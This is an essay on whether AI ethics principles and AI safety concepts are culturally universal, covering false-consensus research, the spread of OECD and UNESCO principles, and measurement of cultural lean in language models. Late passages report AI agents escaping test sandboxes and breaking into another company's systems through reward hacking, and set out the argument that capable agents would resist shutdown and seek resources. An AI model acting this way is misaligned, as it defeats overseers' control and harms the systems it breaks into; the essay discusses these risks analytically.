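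Krueger and Clement used a test for what they call a "truly false" consensus effect to separate sensible projection from excessive projection. Each participant says whether they agree with each of many statements and estimates what percentage of other people do. The researchers subtract the true percentage from each estimate to get the error, then correlate the errors with the participant's own answers. The correlation is positive if the participant projects too much, because they overestimate support mainly for the statements they agree with. If they project by the right amount, there is no correlation.

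Among 122 students at Brown University who judged 40 statements, such as "I like poetry", the average correlation was .16, which is small but clearly above zero. It did not fall when Krueger and Clement warned students about the bias, showed them the true percentage after each estimate, or did both. According to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, large rewards for accuracy don't seem to remove the effect either. But projection also made the students' estimates more accurate. The estimates correlated weakly with the true percentages, and that correlation disappeared once the researchers statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers.

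Dawes's defence works only if the person is effectively a random draw from the population whose opinions they are estimating. The Brown students met this condition poorly, since they were estimating the opinions of American adults in general. An official estimating opinion in another country does not meet it at all. If French and Chinese opinions formed independently, a French official's own opinion would be no evidence about opinion in China. Asking a thousand more French people would make her more confident but no better informed about China.

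On average, people in different countries rank broad values similarly enough that a guess based on one's own country will be fairly accurate in most places outside Africa. It will be less accurate on sex and religion, where countries differ more. So how far an official can safely assume that others share her values depends on the subject, and she cannot tell from her own opinion which subjects are safe.

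People seem to be partly aware of the limits of projection. Krueger and Clement report earlier work in which students projected too much onto the general population and onto their own sex, but not onto the other sex. An official who thinks of her Chinese counterparts mainly as foreigners may therefore project little onto them. She may project more if she thinks of them as fellow engineers, or of both delegations as representing humanity, because she then belongs to the group whose views she is estimating.

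### Do people think that morality is the same for everyone?

False consensus concerns what other people accept, but people may also assume their values are universal because they see their moral views as plain facts that anyone who thought about the matter would recognise. Psychologists use the term "folk moral objectivism" for ordinary people's belief that moral claims are true or false regardless of what anyone thinks.

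People can believe that a value is objective without believing that it applies to everyone. *Folk Moral Objectivism* (Sousa, Allard and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Jews who believe that eating pork is objectively wrong for Jews but not for Christians. Someone can also condemn an act wherever it happens and still regard that judgement as only a personal opinion.

In one of the most influential studies of the subject, Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley (2008) told participants that someone else had rejected a moral statement they agreed with, for example that it is bad to rob a bank to pay for an expensive holiday. Participants could reply that the other person was surely mistaken, that perhaps neither of them was, or that they themselves might be mistaken (described in Pölzler and Wright, 2019, *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*). Goodwin and Darley counted only the first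 reply as objectivist and concluded that people see a strong objective component in their core ethical beliefs.

Their measure was too strict in one respect. A person who admits she might be wrong about bank robbery can still think there is a fact to be wrong about, just as she might about the height of a mountain. Pölzler and Wright raise a different difficulty: the answers varied greatly with the subject. Most people treated the statement about robbery as objective, but most did not treat a statement about stem-cell research that way. Later studies found the same pattern. When participants decided for themselves which statements were moral, the proportion of objectivist answers ranged from 5% to 85%. The options offered also matter. When Pölzler and Wright let people choose among several alternatives to objectivism, about nine in ten answers were one of those alternatives.

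People are more objectivist about a moral statement when they believe that most of their society accepts it, and experimenters have made people more objectivist by raising their estimate of how many others agree. False consensus could therefore increase objectivism, because someone who overestimates support for her view may come to see it as a fact and regard those who reject it as mistaken. This would explain how a parochial view can come to feel like common sense, but it is a conjecture, since psychologists have established each step only separately.

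Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues questioned whether people are objectivists even about serious harm, noting that the two people who disagreed in earlier experiments usually came from the same society. They had American participants read about a man who tests a new knife by stabbing a passer-by at random. One judge calls this wrong and another calls it permissible. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that at least one judge must be mistaken. The average was 5.4 when both judges were American, 4.4 when the second came from an isolated Amazonian people with very different values, and 3.2 when the second was an alien with a non-human psychology. The researchers concluded that people become relativists when they consider minds or cultures far from their own.

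If they are right, the universality assumption should be weakest where cultures differ most, and a negotiator would need only a reminder of how different the other side is to set it aside. Sousa and colleagues doubted this reading. They repeated the experiment with 615 Americans and found much the same pattern, but also asked what participants had assumed about the second judge. Many doubted that the Amazonian or the alien had understood the case, for instance that the judge realised the victim did not want to be stabbed. Participants who thought the two judges had different acts in mind could consider both right without being relativists.

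In a second experiment, Sousa and colleagues specified that the victim was innocent and unwilling, and let participants answer that only the judge who condemned the act was correct. When the other judge was also American, 82% gave this answer. When the other judge was Amazonian, 74% did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the other judge was an alien, 53% did, but this rose to 70% in a further experiment in which the alien could not feel pain but understood that stabbing causes unwanted pain.

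Participants' judgments depended most on whether they saw an injustice. In a final experiment, they read about an Amazonian father who killed a child, which his people accepted. When he killed a healthy child for being unattractive, 92% agreed that the act was wrong independently of any culture's norms, compared with 37% when the child was dying of a contagious disease.

Sousa and colleagues make the stronger case about flagrant injustice, at least where Americans are concerned. Few questions in technology governance are as clear as whether a random stabbing is unjust, and officials may disagree about whether an injustice has occurred at all. People who see a loan refused by software as an injustice to the borrower will probably think that banks everywhere must allow an appeal, but those who see it as a software fault have less reason to think so.

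Given how little the participants knew about the case, it was reasonable for them to guess that the distant judge had misunderstood. But a negotiator who guesses that every disagreement is a misunderstanding will expect the other side to agree once she has explained herself. That expectation is one form of the assumption that one's own values are universal.

Chinese participants also treat some moral principles as universal. In *Moral Believer or Moral Problem-Solver*, Zhang, Tong and Peng (2024) asked 200 people in China about several moral positions and had them rate, from 1 to 7, how far each position they agreed with applied to all times, situations and cultures. The principle that monogamy is the only acceptable form of marriage averaged 5.2, while a country's decision to legalise polygamy after losing many of its men in war averaged 3.6. The comparison is rough because the two positions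 conflict, but a difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how moral people thought each position was. People may be less likely to treat a rule as universal when they can see the particular problem it is meant to solve.

### The same error in research

In 2010 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and the psychologists Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued that behavioural scientists had themselves mistaken one kind of society for all of humanity. Researchers had mostly studied people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, which the three abbreviated to WEIRD, and had presented the results as facts about human beings. Henrich and his colleagues argued that people from these societies are often unusual by world standards, including in how they think about fairness and morality, and are therefore among the worst groups from which to generalise about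 humanity.

Much of the research on projection and objectivism fits this description. Ross and colleagues drew conclusions about "laymen" from Stanford undergraduates. Krueger and Clement recruited students at two universities in Rhode Island, and Sousa and colleagues recruited Americans online. These scientists need not have believed that everyone resembles an American student, since students were nearby and cheap to recruit, and journals accepted the results. But a finding from a convenient sample easily becomes a claim about everyone if nobody tests it elsewhere.

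Such findings sometimes hold when researchers test them elsewhere. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues compared more and less WEIRD samples and found that the size of the results depended more on which effect they tested than on whom they tested. This is evidence against the strongest form of the critique, at least for those 28 experiments. Ross and colleagues were apparently right that people in general project their own views onto others, but they could not have known this from their Stanford studies. An effect can also appear everywhere but vary in size. In the supermarket story, the gap was more than four times as large among Choi and Cha's Korean participants as among their American ones.

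### From students to diplomats

Diplomats and engineers are older than undergraduates and know more about policy, but expertise does not seem to stop people from projecting their views onto others. Alexander Furnas and Tim LaPira (2024) studied Americans who influence policy without holding elected office. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *When elites misperceive the public*, Furnas describes government officials, lobbyists and media figures who all assume that the public agrees with them more than it does. Baldwin, Becker and colleagues put this error at about ten points in *A comment on "The people think what I think"*. Those who strongly supported a policy overestimated public support by that much, and those who strongly opposed it underestimated support by about as much. The two groups' estimates therefore differed by some 20 points, similar to the 17-point gap in the Stanford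 stories.

These professionals were estimating the opinions of their compatriots. A negotiator has to predict what a small group of foreign officials will accept, and she has help that students lack, such as embassy reports and a counterpart who can say no. She also knows that she is dealing with foreigners, which may make her less likely to project her own values onto them. But the foreigners she meets are often the ones most like her. An AI researcher who knows Chinese colleagues from international conferences has met people who share her training and read the same papers, and she may mistake their views for those of the ministry that will decide. Analysts who study rival states can make a similar mistake, known as mirror-imaging.

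Feedback would probably help, but it might not remove the bias. When Krueger and Clement showed students the true percentage after each estimate, the average error fell from about 22 points to 19, but the students still projected too much. A foreign ministry could get similar feedback by recording what it expects another government to accept and comparing this with what that government later signs. This works less well when talks fail, because the ministry may never learn what the other side would have accepted.

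## How did one set of principles become the common language of AI ethics?

Governments as different as Canada's and China's have endorsed the same short list of words, including "transparency" and "fairness". Projection can explain why one drafter expects everyone to share her values, but not how these governments came to use the same words. Institutions in a few rich countries published most of the early guidelines on AI ethics, in terms general enough for almost anyone to accept. International organisations then adopted similar lists, and trade and AI models may have spread the vocabulary further.

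### Who wrote the first guidelines

Companies, ministries and charities began publishing AI principles in large numbers around 2017. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 such documents, 88% of them published after 2016. Private companies issued 19 of the 84 and government agencies 18. African and South American countries were represented only through international organisations.

Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2024), in *Worldwide AI Ethics*, gathered 200 documents from 37 countries, and the imbalance barely changed:

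| Origin | Sample of 84 | Sample of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| United States and United Kingdom | 34 (40%) | 82 (41%) |
| Japan | 4 (5%) | 8 (4%) |
| China | 0 | 11 (5.5%) |
| India | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| Latin America | 0 | 7 (3.5%) |

The counts partly reflect how the researchers searched. Jobin and her colleagues accepted documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, and stopped looking in April 2019, a month before Chinese institutions published the Beijing AI Principles. Corrêa's team could read English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish. Corrêa and colleagues point out that China published 102,161 AI research papers in 2019 and the United States 74,386, so China's 5.5% share of the guidelines is a poor measure of Chinese interest in AI. They suspect there are lively debates in languages and formats they did not search. The counts are better evidence of which documents Western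 scholars and officials had available, and those documents shaped the common vocabulary.

Many of the issuers never claimed to speak for the world. Jobin and colleagues found that 24 of the 84 documents addressed only the issuer's own members or staff. A telephone company that writes rules for its own engineers is not assuming that its values are universal. Readers make that assumption when they combine the company's rules with the other 83 documents and treat the result as world opinion. Jobin and colleagues described a "global convergence", but they also warned that richer countries were shaping the debate and that local knowledge and cultural pluralism might suffer.

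### How the wording became general

Jobin and colleagues compared the documents by sorting their terms under eleven principles. No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Dignity appeared in only 13 and solidarity in 6.

Sorting terms this way makes agreement look greater than it is. "Justice and fairness" covers concerns about biased data, demands for a way to appeal and the sharing of AI's benefits. A bank could address the first by testing its lending software on more varied applicants and still refuse to hear appeals. "Transparency" is just as broad. Some issuers wanted developers to publish source code, while others wanted them to disclose a system's limitations or how much money they had invested in it. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations tended to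 ask for audits, whereas companies mostly proposed technical solutions, a disagreement between regulators and firms that has little to do with civilisations.

Corrêa and colleagues compare two definitions of transparency. ARCC, a framework by the Chinese company Tencent, calls for protecting individuals' "right to know". A guide by the consultancy PwC says that people must be able to examine an AI system's inner workings if they are to trust it, but doesn't mention a right. This is the reverse of what a reader might expect from a Chinese and a Western company. Definitions of fairness vary too. The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, links fairness to economic opportunities for all, while a set of principles from New Zealand asks that AI systems do no unjust harm, a standard a company could meet by doing nothing.

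The organisations that issued AI principles seldom had to find out whether they meant the same thing by them. Almost all the documents that Corrêa and colleagues studied were voluntary guidelines, and only 2% offered practical tools. The principles can also conflict in practice. Jobin and colleagues note that developers may need larger and more diverse data sets to reduce bias, which is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their data. When a list includes both fairness and privacy, whoever builds the system has to decide how to balance them.

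The shared vocabulary also covered some subjects much better than others. Only about 2% of the 200 documents dealt mainly with long-term dangers such as highly capable AI with the wrong goals, although about half mentioned both long-term and immediate problems.

### From the OECD to the G20 and UNESCO

The OECD's principles began with an expert group of more than 50 people, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 (OECD, 2019). The OECD's list of participants includes an official from Singapore, which is not a member country, so the group was somewhat wider than the OECD's membership. OECD ministers adopted the text on 22 May 2019. According to the OECD, 42 countries signed up: its 36 members at the time, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

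Seventeen days later, the trade and digital ministers of the G20 (2019) met in Tsukuba, Japan, with every member present, and issued the OECD-derived principles that their leaders welcomed later that month. China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa had not been among the 42. All six therefore endorsed principles from the OECD's *Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which aims to ensure respect for "human rights and democratic values".

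These governments may have agreed with the principles, or they may have seen no disadvantage in signing. The text is non-binding, and Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers endorse AI principles* lists headings as general as "human-centred values and fairness", which a minister could endorse without caring about them. The endorsement is therefore weak evidence of shared values, but it changed the standing of the vocabulary, since officials could now attribute it to the G20 as well as to a club of mostly rich democracies. It also shows that governments will sometimes accept a text that others wrote, at least when the text commits them to little.

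A much larger group of countries took up this vocabulary in 2021, when the 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. They included the African and Latin American countries that barely appear in the counts of guidelines. The United States, which had produced more guidelines than any other country, had left UNESCO and had no vote. The list of values still opens with human rights, fundamental freedoms and human dignity. But it also includes living in "peaceful, just and interconnected societies", which is not an individual right, and the text gives prominence to the environment, which only 14 of Jobin's 84 documents raised. The wider membership may explain these additions.

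Markets can spread rules to countries that had no say in them. A firm that sells in many countries often saves money by following one set of rules everywhere, and a government that wants to trade has a reason to adopt the rules its partners already use. Privacy law offers a precedent. Project DISCO, a blog backed by the technology industry, reports that the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines underlie many laws in the United States, Europe and Asia, and that trade agreements refer to them. It is less clear whether the AI principles will spread in the same way, because they are newer and vaguer.

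Governments with small markets have less influence. *Global AI cultures* (Natale, Biggio and Arora, 2025) describes much of the Global South as on the "receiving end" of policies from the United States, Europe and China, and notes that large technology companies have refused to comply with requests from African regulators. A regulator in that position might adopt a foreign rule because it is the only one the companies will follow, so her decision would reflect her bargaining power far more than her values.

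### Why human rights became the anchor

Anyone who writes ethical rules for the whole world will be accused of imposing one culture's values on the rest. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2025) observes that drafters typically respond by pointing to human rights, which are supposed to be universal already. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights dates from 1948, and most states have since ratified treaties based on it, so a drafter who cites it doesn't have to argue from scratch. A review for the Council of Europe (2020) found that protecting human rights was integral to existing voluntary frameworks for AI.

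Companies cite human rights at least as readily as governments do. Corrêa and colleagues describe an earlier review of 36 AI documents in which 88% of company documents referred to human rights, against 46% of government documents. The review included only 8 company documents and 13 government ones, so the gap could easily be a quirk of the sample. If it is real, corporate idealism is one possible explanation, but another is that a general promise to respect human rights commits a company to very little.

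In 2020 the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong objected to this use of human rights. In Coeckelbergh's summary, Wong argues that Western countries have often shaped the human rights agenda, that people interpret the same rights in conflicting ways, and that the approach takes too little account of culture. Coeckelbergh adds that people in cultures that emphasise the community may not think individual rights especially important. He also warns that governments may block the rules if they regard them as a new form of colonialism.

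These objections mainly concern acceptance, so they count most against a drafter who cites the Universal Declaration as proof that everyone already agrees. Contrasts between cultures also need care. Coeckelbergh's example contrasts individual privacy in Europe with collective harmony in East Asia, but Chinese law lets individuals refuse some automated decisions, and most variation in values lies within countries. Natale and colleagues warn against such stereotypes. For example, outsiders often portray emotional attachment to robots as peculiarly Japanese, although people elsewhere form such attachments too. Wong's objection is more convincing when it concerns what a particular community or government has said it wants.

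Defenders of universal rights can reply that people everywhere have common needs and that AI creates similar problems everywhere. Software can discriminate in both Brazil and Poland, for example, though perhaps against different groups. The theologian Hans Küng proposed a minimal global ethic of human dignity, human rights, solidarity and peace, arguing that humanity faces common dangers. Coeckelbergh answers that not everyone accepts rights or dignity as the foundation. He also cites critics who find dignity too vague to guide decisions, since people have invoked it both for and against robots that care for the elderly. This complaint is fair, but it would apply even if every culture valued dignity.

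The information ethicists Charles Ess and Rafael Capurro took a middle position. They held that cultures can share some core values while differing in others, and that people should find the common ground through dialogue instead of fixing it in advance. Human rights could then be part of the framework without being all of it. Coeckelbergh connects this view with the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's theory of capabilities, which sets out what people everywhere should be able to do and be but allows different ways of achieving it. In the bank loan example, the shared minimum might be that a borrower can get a mistake corrected, which one country could provide through an individual appeal and another through an ombudsman or a borrowers' association.

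Coeckelbergh favours dialogue but doubts that it can succeed while nationalism is strong. He notes that the United States and the EU invoke human rights as part of their competition with China, while China stresses social stability and rejects Western approaches. Human rights language makes poor common ground when one side uses it against the other. As a fallback, he suggests an argument in the tradition of Thomas Hobbes that states should accept a few minimum rules because unrestrained conflict would be worse for all of them. States could accept such rules without agreeing on morality, but governments bargaining purely for their own security have little reason to protect a minority that one of them mistreats, and human rights exist largely to protect such people.

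### The same words in ten countries

Counting documents can't show how people understand the words in them. For *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts in 10 countries by video for 45 to 60 minutes each. They asked each expert to define five common values (bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy) "based on your cultural context". The researchers had identified 62 suitable people, of whom 17 agreed to take part. Of the 14 interviewed, five came from African countries, three from Bangladesh, two from New Zealand, and one each from Mexico, Jamaica, France and the United States. None came from China, India, Japan or the Arab world.

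On privacy, participants spoke more about families and communities deciding together what to share than about individuals controlling their own data. One said that in Māori culture people "talk about us, rather than I", and privacy laws were criticised for recognising only the individual. Whether people shared data often depended more on how well they knew and trusted the recipient than on formal consent.

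For these experts, transparency meant having grounds for trust. One described farmers who asked how an AI tool knew that rain was coming and became uncomfortable about sharing their data when nobody could tell them. Publishing the source code, as some guidelines recommend, would not have helped them. The experts also thought explainability required explanations in local languages with familiar references.

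They judged fairness largely by who could use a system and who had a part in designing it. One said, "you can't call it fair if people cannot even access it". By that standard, lending software that treats every applicant identically is still unfair if half of a village has no way to apply. They also saw bias as more than unbalanced data. Many thought it resulted from outsiders deciding whose knowledge counts, and one likened applying one's own ethics in an unfamiliar culture to colonialism.

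The interviews also covered how companies and governments apply such values. An expert from Ghana complained that companies moderate nudity by their own rules, although local attitudes and laws differ. Participants wanted communities to control their own data and help write the rules. They also added values that the standard lists tend to neglect, such as respect and collective well-being.

Oguine and colleagues call these differences "translation gaps". They stress that participants did not reject the standard values, and conclude that the main difficulty is interpreting shared values in different places. They propose that local bodies interpret the principles, with some wider coordination, and that companies give communities power over decisions, because consultation alone may only extract their knowledge.

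Interviews with 14 experts can show that a meaning exists but not how common it is. If a fifth of all such experts think of privacy as collective, the chance that a random 14 would include at least one of them is 1 − 0.8¹⁴, or about 96%, so even a few interviews will probably turn up any fairly common view. But if 7 of the 14 expressed it, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 23% and 77%. The experts were also not a random sample, because the researchers chose people they could reach who knew both AI and a particular culture. Oguine and colleagues say that the participants do not represent their cultures.

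It is also unclear how much of the difference is cultural. Asking people to define a word "based on your cultural context" prompts them to mention their culture. The demand that fairness include access may come more from poverty and unreliable electricity than from a distinctive moral tradition, and plenty of Americans would make it too. The study reports no systematic comparison between the French and American participants and the others. The Māori remark is attributed to a participant listed under Bangladesh, so either the attribution is wrong or the speaker was describing someone else's culture. Oguine and colleagues also credit Jobin's survey with showing that fairness metrics mostly encode Western liberal assumptions, but that survey compared the principles in guidelines and did not study metrics.

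Even so, the interviews reveal disagreements that a shared word could hide, such as whether privacy requires each person's consent or lets a community consent for its members. Community consent is not necessarily kinder, since a woman whose relatives decide what she may keep private could have good reason to prefer an individual right. The interviews were with experts, so they cannot show what she would say.

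### AI models as carriers

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could spread a set of values without any official adopting it. People use them for advice and to draft documents, and a model's answers may favour the outlook of the societies that produced most of its training text. Natale and colleagues point out that this text is mostly in English and comes largely from Anglo-American sources.

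To measure the lean, researchers give a model questions from an international opinion survey. They record the probability that the model assigns to each answer and compare it with the share of people in a country who chose that answer. A common score is:

similarity = 1 − Jensen–Shannon distance

To find the distance, researchers average the model's and the country's distributions of answers to get a midpoint, M. They then calculate how far each distribution is from M by summing p × log₂(p ÷ m) over all answers, where p is an answer's probability in that distribution and m is its probability in M. The distance is the square root of the average of the two sums. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common.

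Suppose a model gives "agree" a probability of 80% and "disagree" 20%. In country A, 70% of people agree and 30% disagree, so the midpoint is 75% and 25%. The model's and the country's divergences from that midpoint are about 0.0101 and 0.0092. Their average, 0.0097, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Its square root is 0.10, so the similarity is 0.90. In country B, only 30% agree, and the same steps give a similarity of 0.56. The model is much closer to country A on this question, and researchers average such scores over many questions. Some studies leave out the square root and report one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which would give 0.99 and 0.81 here, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

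In 2023, Esin Durmus and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used the distance score with questions from the World Values Survey and Pew. By default, their model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking the model to answer as someone from a particular country would brought its answers closer to that country's, but sometimes through stereotypes. Translating the questions did not reliably bring them closer. In the same year, Mohammad Atari, Joseph Henrich and colleagues found that the more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled those of OpenAI's GPT models, with a correlation of −.70. Henrich had earlier criticised psychologists for treating Western students as typical human beings, and the GPT models seemed to answer like similar people by default.

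Developers have long since replaced those models. *Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) brings together tests of more than 20 Chinese and Western models, mostly from earlier studies by the same team and others. In dilemmas between two defensible options, models from both regions made similar choices. Overall, they chose truth over loyalty in 93% of cases, the long term over the short term in 84%, and the community over the individual in 72%. Liu and colleagues read the last result as a sign of collectivism, but a model may choose the community simply because more people benefit. Either way, the result does not fit the idea that Western models spread individualism and Chinese models spread collectivism.

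On survey questions, most of the Western models that Liu and colleagues examined were closer to American answers than to Chinese ones, but this lean was often smaller than the models' overall error. Error scores varied much more with the company that built the model than with the country whose answers were used for comparison. Models in the Llama 3 family, from the American company Meta, averaged 1.28 against American answers and 1.35 against Chinese ones, where lower is better. Models from the French company Mistral averaged 0.93 and 0.92.

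Training can also change the default. A version of Llama 3 with extra Chinese training leaned towards Chinese answers, while ChatGLM2-6B, a small Chinese model, showed no strong lean. Liu and colleagues found that extra training in one language improved results for that culture but did little for others. They also found that no approach had yet produced a model that represented many cultures well.

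In one of these tests, telling a model which country to represent made little difference. Researchers asked four small models to predict a country's answers to the World Values Survey, then repeated the test with the wrong country's name in the question. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, one version of Llama 3 scored 0.765 with the right name and 0.764 with the wrong one. Before further training, none of the four models scored more than 0.014 higher with the right name. Training another version of Llama 3 on real survey answers raised its score from 0.613 to 0.823, but it still scored 0.786 with the wrong name. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning how people in general answer surveys.

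Larger models seem to make better use of the country's name. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which major models' default values resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. In that study, naming a country brought later models, such as GPT-4o, closer to its people's answers for 71–81% of countries. This would help users who name their country, but most people asking for ordinary advice probably don't.

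GPT-4o and the other models tested are now old, and their successors may have different defaults. The studies also measured the models' answers, not how those answers affected users. A ministry that asks a chatbot to draft its AI strategy may well get the OECD's headings, but it might have copied them from the OECD without the chatbot.

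## Are the main ideas of AI safety the product of one culture?

A ministry can copy the OECD's moral principles without changing its view of what AI is or how it might go wrong. AI safety research depends on more basic ideas: that intelligence is one general capacity, that almost any capable agent would pursue certain goals, and that people could lose control of the machines they build. Researchers and philosophers in Britain and the United States developed much of this vocabulary, so a critic may ask whether it describes machines or one culture's view of them. Chinese officials and engineers now describe many of the same dangers, although they rank them differently and list them alongside threats to the state.

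### Yuk Hui's many technologies

The philosopher Yuk Hui doubts that even technology is the same thing everywhere. In *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics* (2017), he argues that globalisation has so far been largely one-sided, with trade and machinery spreading one region's way of understanding the world until people took it for the only one.

He presents the problem as an antinomy, Immanuel Kant's term for two claims that contradict each other although each seems well supported. The thesis is that technology is a human universal, because people everywhere make tools that take over work from the body, such as hammers, and tools that store memory outside the head, such as written records. The antithesis is that technology is not universal, because each people's understanding of the cosmos makes some techniques possible and limits others, in ways that usefulness alone does not explain.

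Hui develops the antithesis through "cosmotechnics", which he defines as "the unification of the cosmos and the moral through technical activities". That is, people who make things act on a view of how the world is ordered and how they should live in it. Because these views differ between cultures, Hui concludes that there have been many cosmotechnics. He thinks translation has hidden the differences, since modernising countries looked for equivalents of European terms. He wants to redo those translations, including those of the Greek *technē* (roughly, craft or skill) and *physis* (nature).

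Hui (2020), in *For a Planetary Thinking*, complains that multiculturalism reduces culture to rituals, customs and cuisine and leaves out technology. He draws on the historian Arnold Toynbee's account, in which East Asians turned Europeans away in the sixteenth century because they brought both a religion and a technology. In the nineteenth century, Europeans offered only the technology, and East Asian countries accepted it as a neutral force that their own thought could master. Hui fears that people who still regard technology as neutral will repeat this mistake. He proposes "technodiversity", the creation of different technologies rooted in particular places. He rejects nationalism and doubts that anyone could restore an indigenous past that modern technology has transformed.

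An engineer would object that technology works the same way everywhere. A bridge that stands in Lyon will stand in Chengdu if the ground and materials are the same. AI developers in China and the United States use the same mathematics, and their systems misbehave in similar ways. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A month later, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a British government testing sandbox, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

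Hui could accept all this, because his antithesis is about more than whether a technology works. Physics determines whether the bridge will stand but not whether the valley needs one. However, this reply limits what his argument can show about AI safety. A society with a different cosmology might decide not to build agents that act on their own, or might build them for other purposes, but its cosmology would not by itself make an agent safe once built.

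His argument also requires drawing boundaries between cultures, so Sen's objection to sorting people by civilisation applies here too. An AI engineer in Beijing has probably learned more about her work from the papers her American rivals also read than from classical Chinese cosmology.

Officials would find Hui's proposal of technodiversity hard to use, since a regulator cannot derive a safety test from it. Hui himself writes that how to develop new design practices "remains to be discussed", and he expects intellectuals, more than diplomats, to start his "epistemological diplomacy". The nearest practical policy might be to fund designs that the market neglects, such as specialised AI tools in place of general agents. Whether that would reduce the danger depends partly on what intelligence is.

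### Is intelligence one thing or many?

AI safety researchers often describe systems as more or less intelligent than people, as if intelligence were a single scale. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) calls this view intelligence realism. Realists hold that one universal process underlies all intelligence, and that scientists can discover it and then rank animals, people and machines by how closely each approximates it. Pluralists hold that there are many kinds of intelligence, each inseparable from a particular body and environment, with no common standard for ranking them.

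The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter expressed the realist view as a formula in 2007:

intelligence of an agent = sum over all environments of (weight of the environment × agent's expected success in it)

Suppose there are only two environments, a desert and a forest. Agent A scores 0.9 in the desert and 0.3 in the forest, while agent B scores 0.5 and 0.6. If each environment has a weight of 0.5, A is more intelligent, with a total of 0.60 to B's 0.55. If the forest has a weight of 0.7 and the desert 0.3, B is more intelligent, with 0.57 to A's 0.48. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, but a pluralist denies that any set of weights is right for every agent.

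Oldenburg and colleagues give the example of desert ants, which find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled. This works well in a featureless desert but would fail badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. A realist can reply that ants and people solve the same abstract problem, finding a path under uncertainty, by different means. The pluralist answers that only an outside observer sees a single problem there. But Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a problem with pluralism. If every strategy that lets a creature survive counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that researchers could then study more specific properties, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents.

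They also argue that the two views lead to different research and different rules:

| Question | Realist answer | Pluralist answer |
|---|---|---|
| How should researchers test a system? | Combine many tasks into one score | Test each kind of task separately |
| What is the main danger? | A system that surpasses people in general | Many separate harms, such as biased criminal justice and lost jobs |
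| How can developers make it do what people intend? | Find methods that work everywhere | Find methods for each setting, such as hospitals or roads |
| What should governments regulate? | General capability, whatever the use | Particular uses |

Some safety researchers hope to use AI systems they trust to help supervise more capable ones, a method called scalable oversight. According to Oldenburg and colleagues, this assumes that good behaviour carries over as capability grows. If the pluralist is right, researchers could not rely on that assumption and would need new evidence at each step and in each setting. Governments would also have no single score above which to require a licence. A pluralist diplomat might object to the word "superintelligence" in an agreement because it implies a single scale.

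The danger depends less on this dispute than the table suggests. A system that can find software flaws, deceive its testers and carry out a long plan is dangerous whether it has one general ability or three separate ones. A regulator could set a limit for each ability, which would regulate capability without a universal scale. Existing law already combines regulation by capability with regulation by use. The EU's AI Act, which Oldenburg and colleagues cite as an example of regulating uses, also imposes duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, whatever people use them for.

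New results may not settle the argument. Some of the failures that pluralists cite, such as poor common sense about physical objects, come from models that developers have since replaced. Realists take improvement across many tasks as a sign that a single capacity is growing, while pluralists reply that developers have become better at optimising for their own tests.

Researchers who made their careers in Western countries take both sides of this dispute, so it does not divide East from West. Hutter is a leading realist, while Oldenburg and colleagues cite the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell as a pluralist. Many academics at American universities would agree with a Chinese critic of the single scale.

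### Goals that any capable agent would pursue

Many safety researchers also expect capable agents to seek some of the same things whatever their final aims are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised this idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An agent that aims to cure a disease and one that aims to win at chess would both benefit from more computing power, and neither can succeed if someone switches it off. Each therefore has a reason to acquire resources and resist shutdown, unless its designers find a way to prevent this.

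The argument is about which means serve an aim, so it does not rely on any human temperament, though a critic might suspect projection because people in competitive market societies could easily imagine machines that always want more. Its weaker point is the assumption that an AI system will pursue a stable aim across many situations. Pluralists doubt that AI systems must develop coherent goals, and whether they do probably depends on how developers train them.

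Chinese and American developers train their agents in much the same way and encounter some of the same problems. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* describes a paper by Alibaba's Qwen team about reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing the task as intended. The team called this "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective". OpenAI identified reward hacking as a main reason its agents broke into Hugging Face. Reward hacking is much narrower than seeking power, but an agent that breaks into another company's computers to complete a test has gone some way towards the behaviour Bostrom predicted.

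### The risks in China's framework

Loss of human control is probably not only a Western preoccupation, since Chinese officials include it in guidance for Chinese companies, most recently in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, wrote the framework with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework is not binding, but the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explained in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies.

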